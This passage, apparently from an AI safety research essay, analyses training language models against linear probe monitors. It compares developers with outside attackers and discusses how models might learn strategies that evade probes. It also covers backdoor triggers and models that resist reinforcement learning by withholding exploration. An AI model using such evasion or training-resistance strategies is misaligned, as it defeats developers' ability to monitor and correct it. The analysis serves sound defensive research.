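The developer decides when training stops. Suppose each training step has a 0.1% chance of finding an evasive strategy that training then reinforces. A run of 50 steps would avoid evasion 95% of the time, and a run of 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. The real chance per step is unknown and surely not constant, but the example shows that a good result can be largely due to a short run. The developer can also save checkpoints and keep the best one, so the weights don't have to converge. With an outside attacker, selection favors the attacker, who keeps whichever attempt did best.

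Refitting the probe after each update also gives the developer the last move. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, a linear probe trains long enough between the model's steps that it should be close to its best reply each time. Jin and colleagues note that when one player can always compute a nearly best reply, the game reduces to minimising a single function, which is easier. Linear probes are easy enough to fit that this result applies to them.

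This would be bad news if the game were zero-sum. The model would be minimising the performance of the best possible linear probe, and it would succeed completely if no linear probe could distinguish harmful activations from benign ones. Nanda fears this outcome from repeated refitting.

The actual training loop isn't zero-sum, however. The probe fits a fixed set of labelled answers, while the model's loss depends on the answers it writes. A probe that can't separate the two classes scores every token near zero, which adds roughly 1 per token to the model's loss. Clearly harmless text scores below −1 and adds nothing. The model therefore lowers its loss more by writing something harmless than by making the property unreadable, which may be part of why the refitted probes kept working. An outside attacker doesn't have this option, because a harmless answer means the attack failed.

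The KL penalty also affects this balance. The study computes it only on benign exchanges, so the model can change its answers to harmful requests without directly increasing the penalty. If the penalty also covered harmful requests, it would discourage the model from improving those answers, but not from changing its activations while leaving its outputs the same. A developer who wants the model to improve needs to choose carefully which exchanges the penalty covers.

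A developer also knows how the model was trained. The attacker uses a secret key in the construction that defeats every efficient defender, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the key could easily find the trigger. ARC suggests that watching the whole training process might help in a similar way. A developer could run the same labelled texts through every checkpoint and look for when their activations began to change. An outsider with only the finished weights couldn't do this, though nobody has shown that it would reveal a well-hidden trigger.

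These advantages assume that the developer controls the optimiser. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* cites work in which researchers built models that resist reinforcement learning by not exploring the behaviour the training is meant to draw out. A model that did this on its own would be choosing part of its training data, so the developer would no longer fully control the training.

The advantages also end when the developer releases the model. After that, the weights stay fixed, the monitor changes only when somebody updates it, and anyone with access can keep looking for ways around the monitor for as long as they like.
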